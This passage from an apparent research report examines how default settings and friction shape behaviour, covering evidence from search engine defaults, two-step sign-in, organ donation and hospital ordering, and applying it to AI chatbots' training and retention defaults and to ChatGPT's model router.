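A third group received $10 to make Bing their default for just two days, with no instructions about what to do afterwards. Of the Google users in this group, 81% accepted. Among those who did, 66% were using Bing after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. When Allcott and colleagues asked those who had stayed why they still used Bing, 38% said they preferred it and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to. So out of every 100 people who had changed their default, about 17 stayed because they preferred Bing and about 19 because they forgot to switch back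 or were too lazy to.

"Forgot or too lazy" combines inattention and effort, so Allcott and colleagues used a model of search engine choice to separate them. In the model, the effort of switching deters only people who care little which engine they use, while inattention also keeps people who strongly prefer the other engine from switching. The model fitted the data best with negligible switching effort and 34% of users persistently inattentive.

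This is good evidence that people can stay with a default even when they could easily change it. But the participants had changed the same setting two days earlier with detailed instructions, so they already knew where to find it. Switching may take much more effort for someone who has never opened the menu, and Allcott and colleagues say it could take more effort on phones. Three of them had worked at Microsoft Research, and one had been a litigation consultant for Google.

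### Field trials of defaults and inconvenience

*A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares designs that reduce friction with designs that add it ("sludge"). It uses one result from each of 184 articles, drawn only from randomised field experiments that measured what people did, with about 2.2 million participants in total.

| Design | Number of results | Average d (95% interval) | Change if 50% would otherwise do it |
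|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 14 | 0.58 (0.17 to 1.00) | 24 points (8 to 36) |
| Added inconvenience | 5 | 0.67 (0.14 to 1.19) | 27 points (6 to 40) |
| Active choice | 4 | 0.08 (−0.07 to 0.24) | 4 points (−3 to 11) |

The percentage points come from the logistic conversion. For inconvenience, they are reductions, because it is meant to stop people from doing something. The intervals for defaults and inconvenience overlap almost completely, so the table doesn't show that either is stronger. With only five results, the average effect of inconvenience could be anywhere from slight to very large.

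The published studies may also exaggerate the effects. Luo and colleagues found signs of publication bias and tried two corrections. The average effect across all 184 results was 0.28, which a selection model raised to 0.33 and robust Bayesian meta-analysis reduced to about zero. Both corrections apply to the whole set, so they provide little information about inconvenience in particular. The large cookie banner experiments are better evidence that small obstacles matter, though they cover only one kind of decision.

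Luo and colleagues left out the few experiments with harmful designs, so their figures describe friction that was meant to help people. They call this "beneficial sludge" and give the example of an "are you sure?" message before an impulse purchase. A default that is hard to leave combines a default with friction. Some of the 14 default results may come from defaults like this, in which case their average includes some of the effect of friction.

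### Does a safe default need to be hard to leave?

One objection to safe defaults is that they work only because they are hard to leave. If so, a company that made leaving easy would lose most of the protection, and one that kept it hard would be keeping people on those settings against their will. The hidden "accept all" button partly supports this objection. It protected far more people's data than a neutral banner did, but most of those people would have chosen to share if the button had been visible.

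Defenders of safe defaults reply that an easy opt-out leaves informed users free to change the setting, while the default still protects those who never look at it. The search engine experiment supports the factual part of this reply, since nearly half of the people who had changed their default to Bing were still using it after two months, although they knew how to change it back. A safe default that users can turn off in one step would probably keep much of its effect too, provided that nothing regularly reminds them about the setting.

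The reply also holds only if people who never look are better off with the default, and the same experiment shows they may not be. Allcott and colleagues simulated making Bing the default on every browser. Its market share rose by 39 percentage points, but the average user lost the equivalent of $73 a year because many people kept using Bing despite strongly preferring Google. Inattention can keep people on a default that is bad for them. A safe default is easier to defend when inattentive users lose little by keeping it, as with a chatbot that doesn't train on their conversations.

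In Farronato and colleagues' model, the best cookie banner shows every option and treats closing the banner as acceptance, because most people accept cookies when they have a free choice. This result challenges the case for safe defaults, but the model includes only the effects on the person choosing. If one person's choice can harm others, as when an AI agent deletes files that colleagues share, the majority's preference is a weaker guide to the right default.

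An easy opt-out should also be hard to choose by accident. Some people in the study by Nouwens and colleagues accepted every notice just to make it go away. If a product offers to switch off a safeguard in the middle of a task, many users will probably agree for the same reason. A switch one step away in a settings menu, with a label that states what will happen, is just as available to anyone who wants to opt out, without prompting people who are trying to do something else.

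A company could also start users on a safe setting and ask them to choose after a few weeks, when they know more about the product. Allcott and colleagues simulated a similar policy for search engines, which starts everyone on Bing and later makes them choose. The simulated policy cut Google's market share by 15 percentage points and left users about as well off as before. With a safe setting, some people would choose to leave, which would reduce the protection, but those who stayed would have agreed to it.

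### When friction turns a default into a mandate

A default can amount to a mandate if opting out takes enough effort. Under European privacy law, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and the French regulator says that refusing cookies must be as simple as accepting them. It fined Google €150 million for showing the option to refuse only after an extra click. Many websites have ignored the rule. When Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular British sites in 2019, only 12.6% had a "reject all" button that was as easy to reach as "accept all".

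Making it as easy to refuse as to agree is a sensible rule for consent, because consent is meant to let people make their own choice about their data. The rule fits safe defaults less well, since there can be good reasons to make a safeguard slightly harder to switch off than on. A more useful test is what share of the users who want to turn a safeguard off manage to do so. If 95 out of 100 succeed within a day, the setting is a default, but if only 30 do, it is mandatory for the other 70.

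The test of whether a default amounts to a mandate is how it affects people who definitely want to opt out. When "accept all" was hidden behind a settings page, about seven in ten people who would have accepted did not. That doesn't make the design a mandate, because most of them probably cared little either way, and anyone with a strong reason to accept could have taken the extra four seconds.

An opt-out is also of no use to people who think it doesn't exist. Some participants in the study by Nouwens and colleagues felt that the notices had forced them to accept, although they could have refused on the second page.

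A company may have good reasons to impose a mandate, such as requiring approval before any user's agent deletes a production database. It would do better to lock such a setting openly than to bury the switch under five menus, because the users who find a buried switch are the most persistent ones, who are not necessarily the most careful.

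## When a default effect should carry over to an AI safeguard

Pension plans, electricity tariffs and cookie banners have little in common with an AI agent that asks before it deletes a file. Results from them are a useful guide to AI safeguards only if the conditions that made those defaults work also hold in the AI product. The case for expecting similar results has four premises:

1. Most users have weak or unformed preferences about the setting.
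2. Leaving the default costs effort.
3. Staying on it costs little.
4. The setting itself controls the harmful event.

If the first three hold, most users will keep a safe default. If the fourth holds too, harm should fall.

### How the premises fit together

Felder and Abbasi (2025), in *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?*, use a simple model of why opt-out laws should produce more donors, and it also works for software. Let v be how strongly a user prefers having a protection to not having it, so that v is negative for someone who would rather do without. Let c be the cost of changing the setting. If protection is off by default, only users with v above c switch it on. If it is on by default, only users with v below −c switch it off. Writing F(x) for the share of users whose v is below x, the difference the default makes is

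gap = F(c) − F(−c)

The size of a default effect is the share of users whose preference, in either direction, is too weak to justify the effort of changing the setting. A default therefore does little if users have strong preferences or can change the setting easily.

Suppose users' preferences, v, follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and c is 0.5. About 31% of users would switch the protection on, and about 69% would keep it if it were already on, so the gap is 38 points. If the protection keeps interrupting people and this lowers v by 1 for everyone, only about 31% would keep it and about 7% would switch it on, so the gap shrinks to 24 points.

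The fourth premise determines how much harm the gap prevents. If the protection stops 99% of accidents for the people who have it, a 38-point gap prevents about 38 of every 100 accidents that would happen if nobody were protected. If it stops 10%, the same gap prevents about four.

The second premise is the least essential, because a user who never thinks about a setting behaves as if c were very large. In the search engine experiment by Allcott and colleagues, inattention explained better than effort why people stayed with the default. But inattention can't keep users on a default that they keep noticing.

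### Account security, where all four premises hold

Two-step sign-in requires proof of identity besides the password, such as a tap on the user's phone. Few people turn it on unprompted. In 2018, seven years after Google introduced it, fewer than 10% of Gmail users had done so, according to the security company Sophos.

Price was not the main obstacle to the use of two-step sign-in among Microsoft's customers. Microsoft described its attempts to increase use in a November 2023 blog post. In 2017, only 0.7% of the monthly users of its sign-in system for organisations used two-step sign-in. Microsoft made the feature free for all customers in 2018, and a year later the figure was 1.8%. In 2019 it began switching the feature on for every new customer organisation, as part of a bundle called security defaults, and more than 80% left it on. In 2022 it started doing the same for existing customers,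 and more than 94% kept it. By late 2023, just over 37% of users had two-step sign-in, and security defaults accounted for more than half of that use. Changes in working habits during the pandemic also increased use.

The 94% figure probably overstates how well such a default would hold in general. Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, wrote that Microsoft was targeting organisations that had changed no security settings since they joined. Those are the customers most likely to keep any default. The opt-out was real, since their administrators saw a prompt and could delay for up to 14 days or refuse.

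Google enrolled people on a larger scale. Mardini and Kim (2021), in *Making sign-in safer and more convenient*, announced that the company would enrol another 150 million users in two-step verification by the end of the year and require two million YouTube creators to turn it on. Google chose accounts that already had backup ways to sign in. Fortune (2021) reported that Google would first enrol people who signed in regularly, used its products on their phones and had recovery details on file. For them, the extra step was usually a single tap.

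Both companies therefore took care to make the default easy to keep. Microsoft asked ordinary users for the second proof of identity only when factors such as location or device made it necessary, but it asked administrators every time. Administrators at Microsoft's customers could switch the feature off, but mostly other employees had to deal with the prompts, so the feature staying on is better evidence of administrators' patience than of employees'.

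*DuoLungo* (2026), a usability study of a two-step sign-in system that a school required people to use, offers some evidence that preferences are weak. Of its 57 participants, 77% agreed that the system made their accounts more secure, but 70% said using it had not motivated them to adopt two-step sign-in elsewhere. However, two-thirds already used two-step sign-in for some other account, so many of the 70% may have had little left to adopt.

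The companies also published figures on compromised accounts, meaning accounts that an attacker had got into:

| Who had two-step sign-in | Reported fall in compromised accounts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million users enrolled by Google | 50% | The same users before and after |
| Organisations on Microsoft's security defaults | 80% | Organisations without them |
| Microsoft's consumer accounts, after a 2013 mandate | More than 80% | Before and after the mandate |
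| Business accounts on Microsoft's system | 99.2% | Accounts without two-step sign-in |

Google's figure of a 50% drop in compromised accounts comes from *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022), which doesn't report how many people opted out. 9to5Google described the figure as a comparison with people who were not enrolled, but Kim told Dark Reading (*Google Cuts User Account Compromises in Half With Simple Change*) that it was the drop among users after they got two-step sign-in. Kim's account is more reliable because Kim was the person responsible. Kim added that the first users enrolled might have been unusually careful already, in which case later groups would benefit more. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the new setting from changes in how often criminals attacked.

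The 80% figure for security defaults has a different weakness, because Microsoft has not shown what the difference would be between similar organisations. Microsoft tells organisations with its paid security licences that security defaults are probably not right for them, so the organisations without security defaults include both larger customers with their own stricter rules and customers with no protection at all. Larger customers may also attract more attacks.

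The best evidence for the fourth premise is *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* by Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), who also worked for Microsoft. Specialists reviewed a sample of business accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022, and confirmed 1,525 break-ins on accounts with two-step sign-in and 15,195 on accounts without it. Meyer and colleagues then used a random sample of all accounts to estimate how many break-ins the reviews had missed. They estimated that 0.0079% of accounts with two-step sign-in were compromised, compared with 1.0071% of accounts without it, which gives the 99.2% reduction.

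Nobody assigned accounts to the two groups at random, and organisations that use two-step sign-in are probably more careful in other ways. Meyer and colleagues also ran a check that is less open to this objection, using 7,861 protected accounts whose passwords had leaked and been tried by attackers. Two-step sign-in stopped 98.6% of the attacks. Those attackers already had the right password, so being careful with passwords can't explain the result.

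The default's own effect is smaller than 99% because some of the people it reaches were already protected in other ways. Meyer and colleagues note, for example, that companies such as Google already asked for extra proof when a sign-in looked suspicious. The default still clearly helps. It blocks the attack without anyone having to make a good judgement at the time, and it works the same way for a user who has forgotten it exists. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain because the companies that sell the products supplied all the figures.

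### Organ donation, where other people decide the outcome

A donor register differs from a sign-in setting because recording someone as a donor doesn't by itself lead to a transplant. The person has to die in circumstances that allow donation, a hospital has to notice that they could donate and act on it, and in most countries the family has to agree.

Felder and Abbasi's model predicts more donors under opt-out only if the legal default decides what happens when the dead person left no instructions. They say families generally don't override the default, but English families often do, and Jansen and colleagues report that Dutch families also refused in more than half of the cases where the register recorded only "no objection". The new Dutch law doubled the register from 7 million to 14 million people, but the share of all potential donors for whom doctors obtained consent stayed at about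 35% from 2017 to 2025. In England, that share was 37.0% in the three years before the pandemic and 35.6% from 2022 to 2025.

Studies that compare more countries disagree about how opt-out defaults affect transplants and donor numbers. In one of the two most recent, both from October 2025, Felder and Abbasi compared 26 countries from 2002 to 2022. Opt-out countries had 56.3 transplants from deceased donors per million people a year, versus 49.4 in opt-in countries. Adjusting for health spending and religion raised the difference to about 9.6, with a standard error of 3.9.

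The countries differ in ways that statistical adjustment may not capture. Ten of the 16 opt-out countries were mostly Catholic, compared with two of the ten opt-in countries. Earlier research had linked Catholicism with higher donation. Only the Netherlands changed its law during the period, so the study mainly compares different countries rather than the same country under two laws.

Güntürkün and colleagues avoided some of that problem by following six countries that switched. Deceased donors rose by 7% on average, but the interval ran from roughly −4% to +18%, so the data don't rule out the 16% gain that Johnson and Goldstein estimated in 2003. Results also varied widely by country. Donors rose by about 5 per million in Argentina and Wales, fell by 3 per million in England, where the pandemic began just before the switch, and showed no significant change in the other three countries.

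Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024) reached a more negative conclusion in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*. They compared donor rates before and after the switch to opt-out in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, allowing for each country's existing trend. The odds of donation were 1.7% lower than the trend predicted, with an interval from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise. A model in which the law had no effect fitted the data about 160 times better than one in which it had an effect. That is partly because the second model allowed for a wide range of effects, which counts against it if the true effect is small. The interval is more informative and leaves room for only a slight gain. But only five of 39 opt-out countries had usable data, and the analysis had no comparison group of countries that kept opt-in.

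These results are consistent with little or no average gain, and with larger gains in a few countries that may have improved their hospital systems at the same time. Law is not the main influence. Spain and England have similar legal frameworks, but Spain had 46.7 donors per million people in 2022, far more than England, according to *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems*.

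In Felder and Abbasi's data, opt-out countries had 6.8 fewer transplants from living donors per million people, which almost exactly cancelled their advantage in transplants from deceased donors. The totals were 62.41 and 62.36. They attribute about half of the difference in living donation to the larger supply of organs from deceased donors. The argument for safe defaults therefore also has to assume that users keep up their other precautions.

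### Default orders in hospitals

Hospital ordering software is a closer comparison for AI products that people use at work. Doctors use it to order tests, drugs and consultations, and the hospital can select some of these in advance. A busy doctor often has no firm view on a routine order, and cancelling it takes a few seconds.

Raban, Gates and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, reviewed nine changes to default settings in these records, and all nine shifted what doctors ordered. In one hospital, doctors ordered a platelet count after 7% of platelet transfusions. The share rose to 59.4% when the software selected the count in advance and fell to 7.5% when the hospital reversed the change. The reversal is strong evidence that the default caused the rise. However, most of the nine studies had weak designs, and few tracked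 patients' health.

In one of the nine, a default changed orders without changing the quantity that matters. A hospital that had no default for opioid painkillers at discharge set one of 10 or 20 tablets. The share of prescriptions for 10 tablets rose from 20.6% to 43.3%, but the average number of tablets per prescription did not change.

The largest trial tested default orders for palliative care, which aims to relieve the symptoms and stress of serious illness. Courtright, Madden and colleagues (2024), in *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, studied people aged 65 or over with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure in 11 American hospitals. All the hospitals began with usual care, in which a doctor had to order a palliative care consultation. They then switched, in random order, to a system that ordered the consultation automatically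 and let the doctor cancel it. The main analysis covered 24,065 patients who stayed at least three days.

| Result | Usual care | Default order |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who had a consultation | 16.6% | 43.9% |
| Average wait for the consultation | 4.6 days | 3.4 days |
| Median length of stay | No detectable difference (−0.5%, interval −3.5% to 2.5%) | |
| Deaths in hospital | 4.2% | 4.7% (not a significant difference) |

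The 27-point rise in consultations equals the average effect in published studies of yes/no choices, and this trial was large and randomised. But length of stay, which Courtright and colleagues had chosen as the main outcome, did not change. Some outcomes closer to the consultation did change. Patients in the default group had 40% higher odds of leaving hospital with a do-not-resuscitate order and 30% higher odds of moving to a hospice.

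Part of the explanation is that many automatic orders did not lead to a consultation. *A scalable strategy to increase inpatient palliative care* (Raeke, 2024), an account from the university that ran the trial, reports that doctors cancelled fewer than 10% of the orders. Yet fewer than half of the patients saw a specialist, perhaps because the hospitals had too few of them. A hospital that counted only the orders left in place would have recorded a success rate above 90%.

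Raeke also reports a planned secondary analysis, which found that consultations that happened only because of the default shortened the median stay by 9.6%. If the default added consultations for 27% of patients, the effect across all patients would be roughly 0.27 × 9.6%, or 2.6%, which is inside the trial's interval but close to its edge. The consultations may therefore have helped the patients who received them, with an average effect across all patients too small for the trial to detect. This calculation is rough because medians don't average exactly this way and the secondary analysis rests on more assumptions than the main one.

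Patients can also decline a default referral. CancerNetwork describes a 2025 trial that referred cancer patients to palliative care by default. Doctors left the referral in place for 265 patients, and 166 of them (62.6%) agreed to it.

A preselected order requires nothing more of the doctor, whereas an alert that interrupts requires attention every time. Raban and colleagues excluded alerts from their review, but they cite earlier research in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 100% of them. Many of those overrides were correct, because the software often warned about safe orders. This contrast suggests that whether the third premise holds depends heavily on design. The premise also failed in the British pension plan with a 12% default, where most employees moved off the default within a year.

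### What the premises predict for AI products

Data settings are most like two-step sign-in, and approval prompts and human review are most like the palliative care orders. But the doctor dealt with one order per patient, while an agent's user may face dozens of prompts in an afternoon. The predictions in the table are based on these comparisons, and the last row gives the result that would be the strongest evidence against each prediction.

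| Premise | Data retention and training settings | Agent permission settings | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences are weak | Holds for most users | Holds for new users, and weakens as they use the agent more | Mixed, because the employer sets the rule and the reviewer does the work |
| Leaving costs effort | Holds, because the user has to find a menu | Holds weakly, because approving without reading takes one click | Holds for removing the review step, but not for skimming |
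| Staying costs little | Holds, unless the company withholds features from users who stay | Fails, because each prompt interrupts the task | Fails, because each case takes time |
| The setting controls the harm | Holds for training, and partly for leaks, which also depend on the company's security | Holds only if the user notices the dangerous request | Holds only if the reviewer notices the error |
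| **Prediction** | Most users keep whichever option the company presets, and the share of chats available for training changes by about as much | Experienced users switch prompts off or approve nearly everything, so accidents fall much less than the settings data suggest | The review step stays in place, but reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as the number of cases grows |
| **Evidence against it** | Most users leave an unprotective default within months, without a prompt | Experienced users stop dangerous actions as often as new users do | Reviewers catch as many errors under a heavy load as under a light one |

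## Account settings in AI products: data retention, training use and model choice

Personal accounts at the main chatbot companies allow training on conversations by default, so inertia keeps people on the less protective option. No chatbot company appears to have published the share of its users who switched training off. The evidence on how people respond comes from surveys, one coding tool, and a 2025 change to how ChatGPT picked the model that answers.

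### What the settings govern

AI companies store chatbot conversations for some period, a practice called retention. They may also train new models on these conversations, and employees or contractors may read them. If a user rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, the conversation becomes feedback data, which often has its own rules. The setting most users see controls whether the company trains on their conversations, though at some companies it also changes how long the company keeps them.

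King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, opened new accounts to collect what users see there, and analysed 28 documents by hand. They concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumer chats by default, counting a change that Anthropic announced shortly before the study came out. The evidence on Amazon is thinner because its privacy policy doesn't mention AI training, so they relied on a notice inside the chatbot that Amazon may review and keep interactions to improve its AI models.

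The companies differed more in how long they kept chats and how they handled personal details. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default, and users could choose three or 36 months instead. If human reviewers had read a chat, Google kept it for three years, detached from the user's account, so choosing three months presumably doesn't shorten that period. Google and OpenAI advised users not to type anything personal that they wouldn't want others to see. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training.

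King and colleagues could determine what the companies told users, but not what went into the training data. They expect that most users will not opt out unless the company clearly prompts them or makes opting out easy. That is plausible, but their source is a 2008 book about nudges, and they had no data on what chatbot users do.

### What opting out leaves untouched

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), opting out of training covers only new conversations. A later copy of the page adds that if the user rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate control for training on full coding environments, and changing the ChatGPT setting doesn't affect that control.

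Suppose someone opts out of training after a year of using ChatGPT, then gives a thumbs down to a bad answer about their medication. The opt-out doesn't cover the year of earlier conversations, and the one about medication may also be used for training. They could easily believe that the setting protected all of them.

Anthropic goes further, promising that when a Claude user turns training off, it will not use previous or new chats in future training. The change does not affect models already trained or training runs already under way. If the user rates an answer, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years. If its automated systems flag a chat as breaking the rules, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven.

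Both companies also offer a private mode for single conversations, called Temporary Chat at OpenAI and Incognito at Anthropic, and neither trains on those chats. This mode is useful for sensitive questions, but unlike the account setting, it works only if the user remembers to choose it each time.

### Anthropic's change of 2025

Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer conversations only if the user had explicitly allowed it. On 28 August, its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that it was "giving users the choice" to share their data. The change covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including coding sessions on those accounts, but not business customers. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) described this change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Wheeler works for Open Terms Archive, a project that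 records changes to companies' terms.

Existing Claude users saw a pop-up window with Anthropic's new terms and a switch for training. The research firm EMARKETER reported that Anthropic had set the switch to "on". Users could put off the decision at first, and the law firm Goldfarb told its clients that the deadline was 28 September. Anthropic later moved the date to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After that date, users had to choose a setting to continue using Claude.

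The screen therefore worked like an active choice with one answer already filled in. Users eventually had to respond, but anyone who accepted the terms without touching the switch had agreed to training. Pre-ticked cookie boxes work the same way, and they made a large difference to how many people accepted cookies.

The same switch also set retention. Anthropic extended retention from 30 days to five years for people who allowed training, and users could not allow training while keeping the 30-day period. The new terms applied to new chats and to old chats that users resumed.

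Anthropic is unusually well placed to measure a default effect because it has run both defaults on the same product. It knows what share of users allowed training before and after the change. But comparing those shares would mix the effect of the default with the effect of the pop-up, which showed the question to everyone, unlike the old setting. Comparing existing users who saw the switch set to "on" with a random group who saw it with neither answer selected would give a cleaner estimate.

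### Personal accounts and work accounts

GitHub was one of two companies selling programming tools that changed their defaults in the spring of 2026. Its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) gave users of its coding assistant, Copilot, 30 days' notice that GitHub would by default train on their prompts, Copilot's suggestions and the surrounding code. The change took effect on 24 April for individual plans. GitHub may train on the parts of a private repository (a store of code closed to outsiders) that Copilot handles while someone works there, but not on the rest. People who had already refused to let GitHub collect this data for product improvement stayed opted out. Students and teachers with free Pro accounts were exempt, according to heise online's *Only with opt-out*.

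Vercel, which hosts websites, set a different default for each plan. Its *Updates to Terms of Service* (2026) gave users of the free Hobby plan until 31 March to opt out before the company could train on their code or share it with other AI companies. People who opted out later could stop further sharing, but Vercel couldn't take back what it had already shared. For paying Pro customers, training was off unless they turned it on.

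For the big chatbots, Tom's Guide, a consumer technology site, compared the controls in 2026.

| Product | Personal accounts | Business accounts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On for Free, Plus and Pro | Off, and an organisation can opt in | OpenAI, OpenAI, March 2026 |
| Claude | On unless the user switches it off | Off by default | Anthropic, August 2025, and Tom's Guide, 2026 |
| Microsoft Copilot | On | Off for the work version, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Tom's Guide, 2026 |
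| GitHub Copilot | On for Free, Pro and Pro+ | Off | GitHub, from April 2026 |
| Vercel | On for Hobby | Off for paid Pro (opt-in) and Enterprise (no opt-in) | Vercel, March 2026 |

King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, in which businesses get by default the privacy that consumers have to ask for. Payment only partly explains the difference, since ChatGPT Plus and Claude Max subscribers also pay but start with training on. A more likely explanation is that business customers have firm preferences and staff whose job is to read contracts. They would soon turn off a default that allowed training, and it might lose the company the sale. Zed, which makes a code editor and trains on user data only if the user opts in, cited procurement teams' expectations as one reason for rewriting its terms in 2026. Companies seem to turn training on by default where users' preferences are weak,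 which is also where defaults have the most effect.

The effort needed to opt out of training varies widely. Tom's Guide found that changing the ChatGPT setting took less than a minute. At Google, users who turn off the relevant setting also lose their saved chat history. Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, have to change one setting in Grok and another on the social network X, because Grok also trains on public X posts. Meta gives American users no simple way to opt out, so training is closer to mandatory than to a default for them.

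### How many people opt out

The closest thing to a published figure comes from Cursor, a code editor with a "privacy mode" that bars training on the user's code. Cursor's *Security* page stated that more than 50% of users had the mode on, a figure the programmer Willison (2025) noted in May 2025. A newer copy of the page omits the figure.

That 50% doesn't show how many people chose privacy, because Cursor at the time forced the mode on by default for every member of a team. Cursor did not publish the share of users who belonged to teams. If it was 40%, only about 17% of everyone else would have had to turn the mode on to reach 50%. If it was 10%, about 44% would have had to. Programmers working on an employer's code also have more reason than most chatbot users to care about the setting.

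The best figure for training opt-outs among chatbot users is self-reported. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 354 American adults who turned to chatbots for emotional support at least once a month. Each person considered four of nine privacy controls. Of those who considered the training opt-out, 14% said they had used it in such conversations, compared with 46% for deleting a conversation. About 157 people would have seen the opt-out question, so sampling error alone gives the 14% estimate a range of roughly 9% to 19%.

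The 14% figure may be too high for chatbot users in general, because these people were discussing their anxiety and their relationships, which most people would rather keep private. The sample was also younger and better educated than the population. On the other hand, someone who opted out years ago and forgot would not have reported it.

Many participants did not understand the control, and some couldn't tell whether their conversations would train only their own chatbot or everyone's. The opt-out also ranked last of the nine for how protected people felt, with odds of a higher rating about 75% lower than for the option to delete a conversation. Kwesi and colleagues found that the switch drew attention to a risk many participants hadn't considered. A company that shows the setting more prominently may therefore worry its users more, which gives it little commercial reason to do so.

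People also rarely look for these settings. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, gave ten computer science students a copy of the ChatGPT interface and tasks that involved personal details, such as drafting emails and summarising documents, without telling them the study was about privacy. In the first session, no student looked for the training or memory controls. In the second, a panel that included shortcuts to both controls appeared when a student tried to send a message with sensitive details, and eight of the ten explored them. The sample is tiny, the personal details were invented, and exploring a control isn't the same as using it. But these students knew more about software than most people, so lack of skill can't explain why they ignored the settings.

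There is no direct figure for the share of personal accounts with training turned off, so the ranges below are inferred from similar settings. No company has confirmed them.

| How the user meets the setting | Inferred share with training off | What the inference rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Training is on, and the switch is in a menu | 2% to 15% | Two-step sign-in before companies enrolled people (about 2% at Microsoft, under 10% at Google), and the 14% in the survey |
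| The user must answer a screen with training already switched on | 15% to 40% | Cookie banners (16% to 24% did not accept everything) and Apple's tracking prompt (about 56% refused) |

The upper limit for the screen is below Apple's 56% because Apple's prompt has no pre-filled answer and its design favours refusal. ChatGPT belongs in the first row. The second row fits people who used Claude in autumn 2025.

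Several things could push the true share towards the low end. Some users don't know that training happens, and others have given up. About one in six participants in the survey by Kwesi and colleagues thought no control could protect them. The switch's label also matters. OpenAI calls it "Improve the model for everyone", which makes opting out sound selfish, and King and colleagues class it as guilt-shaming. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) quotes a user who complained that the company had renamed the switch while the guides still gave its old name. A Tom's Guide writer found the switch easily, but was already looking for it.

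Users who opt out of training can also lose a feature. When OpenAI first let ChatGPT users opt out, they had to give up their chat history too, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT adds training data opt-out and becomes more business-friendly* reported. OpenAI later separated the two. Beebom's *OpenAI Finally Relents; You Can Disable Model Training in ChatGPT* welcomed the change because the old arrangement had in effect punished people for choosing privacy. Google's current arrangement has much the same drawback.

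News coverage, a deadline or an email about new terms would raise the share of users who opt out, and so would a user base of programmers or people with confidential work. The figure also depends on what the company counts. If 100 of 1,000 users opt out and each writes five times as many messages as the others, they are 10% of accounts but account for 36% of messages. Counting dormant accounts as users lowers the share of accounts further but does not change the share of messages.

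### When ChatGPT picked the model

The clearest before-and-after figures for any chatbot default concern the choice of model. ChatGPT users could once choose between fast models and slower "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The default was a fast model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router, a program that reads each query and "switches to deeper reasoning when needed" (Fortune, 2025). Users who didn't choose a model then got a reasoning model whenever the router classified their question as needing one.

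On 10 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published the share of users who used a reasoning model each day. Willison quoted the figures and noted how few people had used the old menu to upgrade.

| Plan | Before the router | After the router | Change in points | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Under 1% | 7% | More than 6 | At least 1.1 |
| Plus | 7% | 24% | 17 | 0.8 |

Both effect sizes, calculated with the logistic conversion, are above the uncorrected average of 0.68 for published studies of defaults. Most of those studies measured a choice between two fixed options, whereas here the size of the change depended mainly on how often the router selected a reasoning model. If OpenAI had tuned the router to select one twice as often, the effect sizes would have been higher even if users had behaved the same way.

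The Plus figure comes from an unusual week, when other things also changed. GPT-5 was heavily publicised, and Altman's figures came only days after its launch, when curious users were probably trying out everything. OpenAI also retired several older models on launch day, including GPT-4o, the previous default (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). According to VentureBeat, it gave paying users back GPT-4o and two older reasoning models within days.

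Altman did not separate people whom the router had sent to a reasoning model from people who had picked one. The measure also counts anyone who used such a model once in a day, so it doesn't show how much of their use changed. Still, the router probably caused most of the rise among free users. Fewer than one in a hundred had been choosing a reasoning model themselves, and novelty alone can't easily explain the increase. The router's effect on Plus subscribers is less certain, because they had more reason to explore a new model themselves.

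OpenAI reversed the default in December 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that people on the free plan and the $5 Go plan went back to a fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, and had to select reasoning by hand. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. OpenAI said that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. A source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. Reasoning models also cost more to run.

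Free users had apparently responded to an unwelcome default by opening the app less often, which would not have shown up in settings data. The third premise, that users lose little by staying on the default, had failed because of the wait. The reversal could also have been a strong test of the router's effect, as a reversal was for the platelet-count default, but OpenAI does not appear to have published how far reasoning use fell afterwards.

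The router also had a protective function, automatically sending conversations with signs of psychological distress to models meant to handle them. Free users lost this in the rollback, and few of those in distress are likely to switch models themselves, since hardly any free users changed models on a given day before the router. How much they lost depends on how well the fast model handles these conversations. In OpenAI's own tests, which The Decoder reproduces, GPT-5.2 Instant scores as well as or better than the reasoning models on most safety benchmarks, including those for mental health and emotional reliance. These tests don't measure how distressed users fared before and after the change.

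## Permission settings for AI agents

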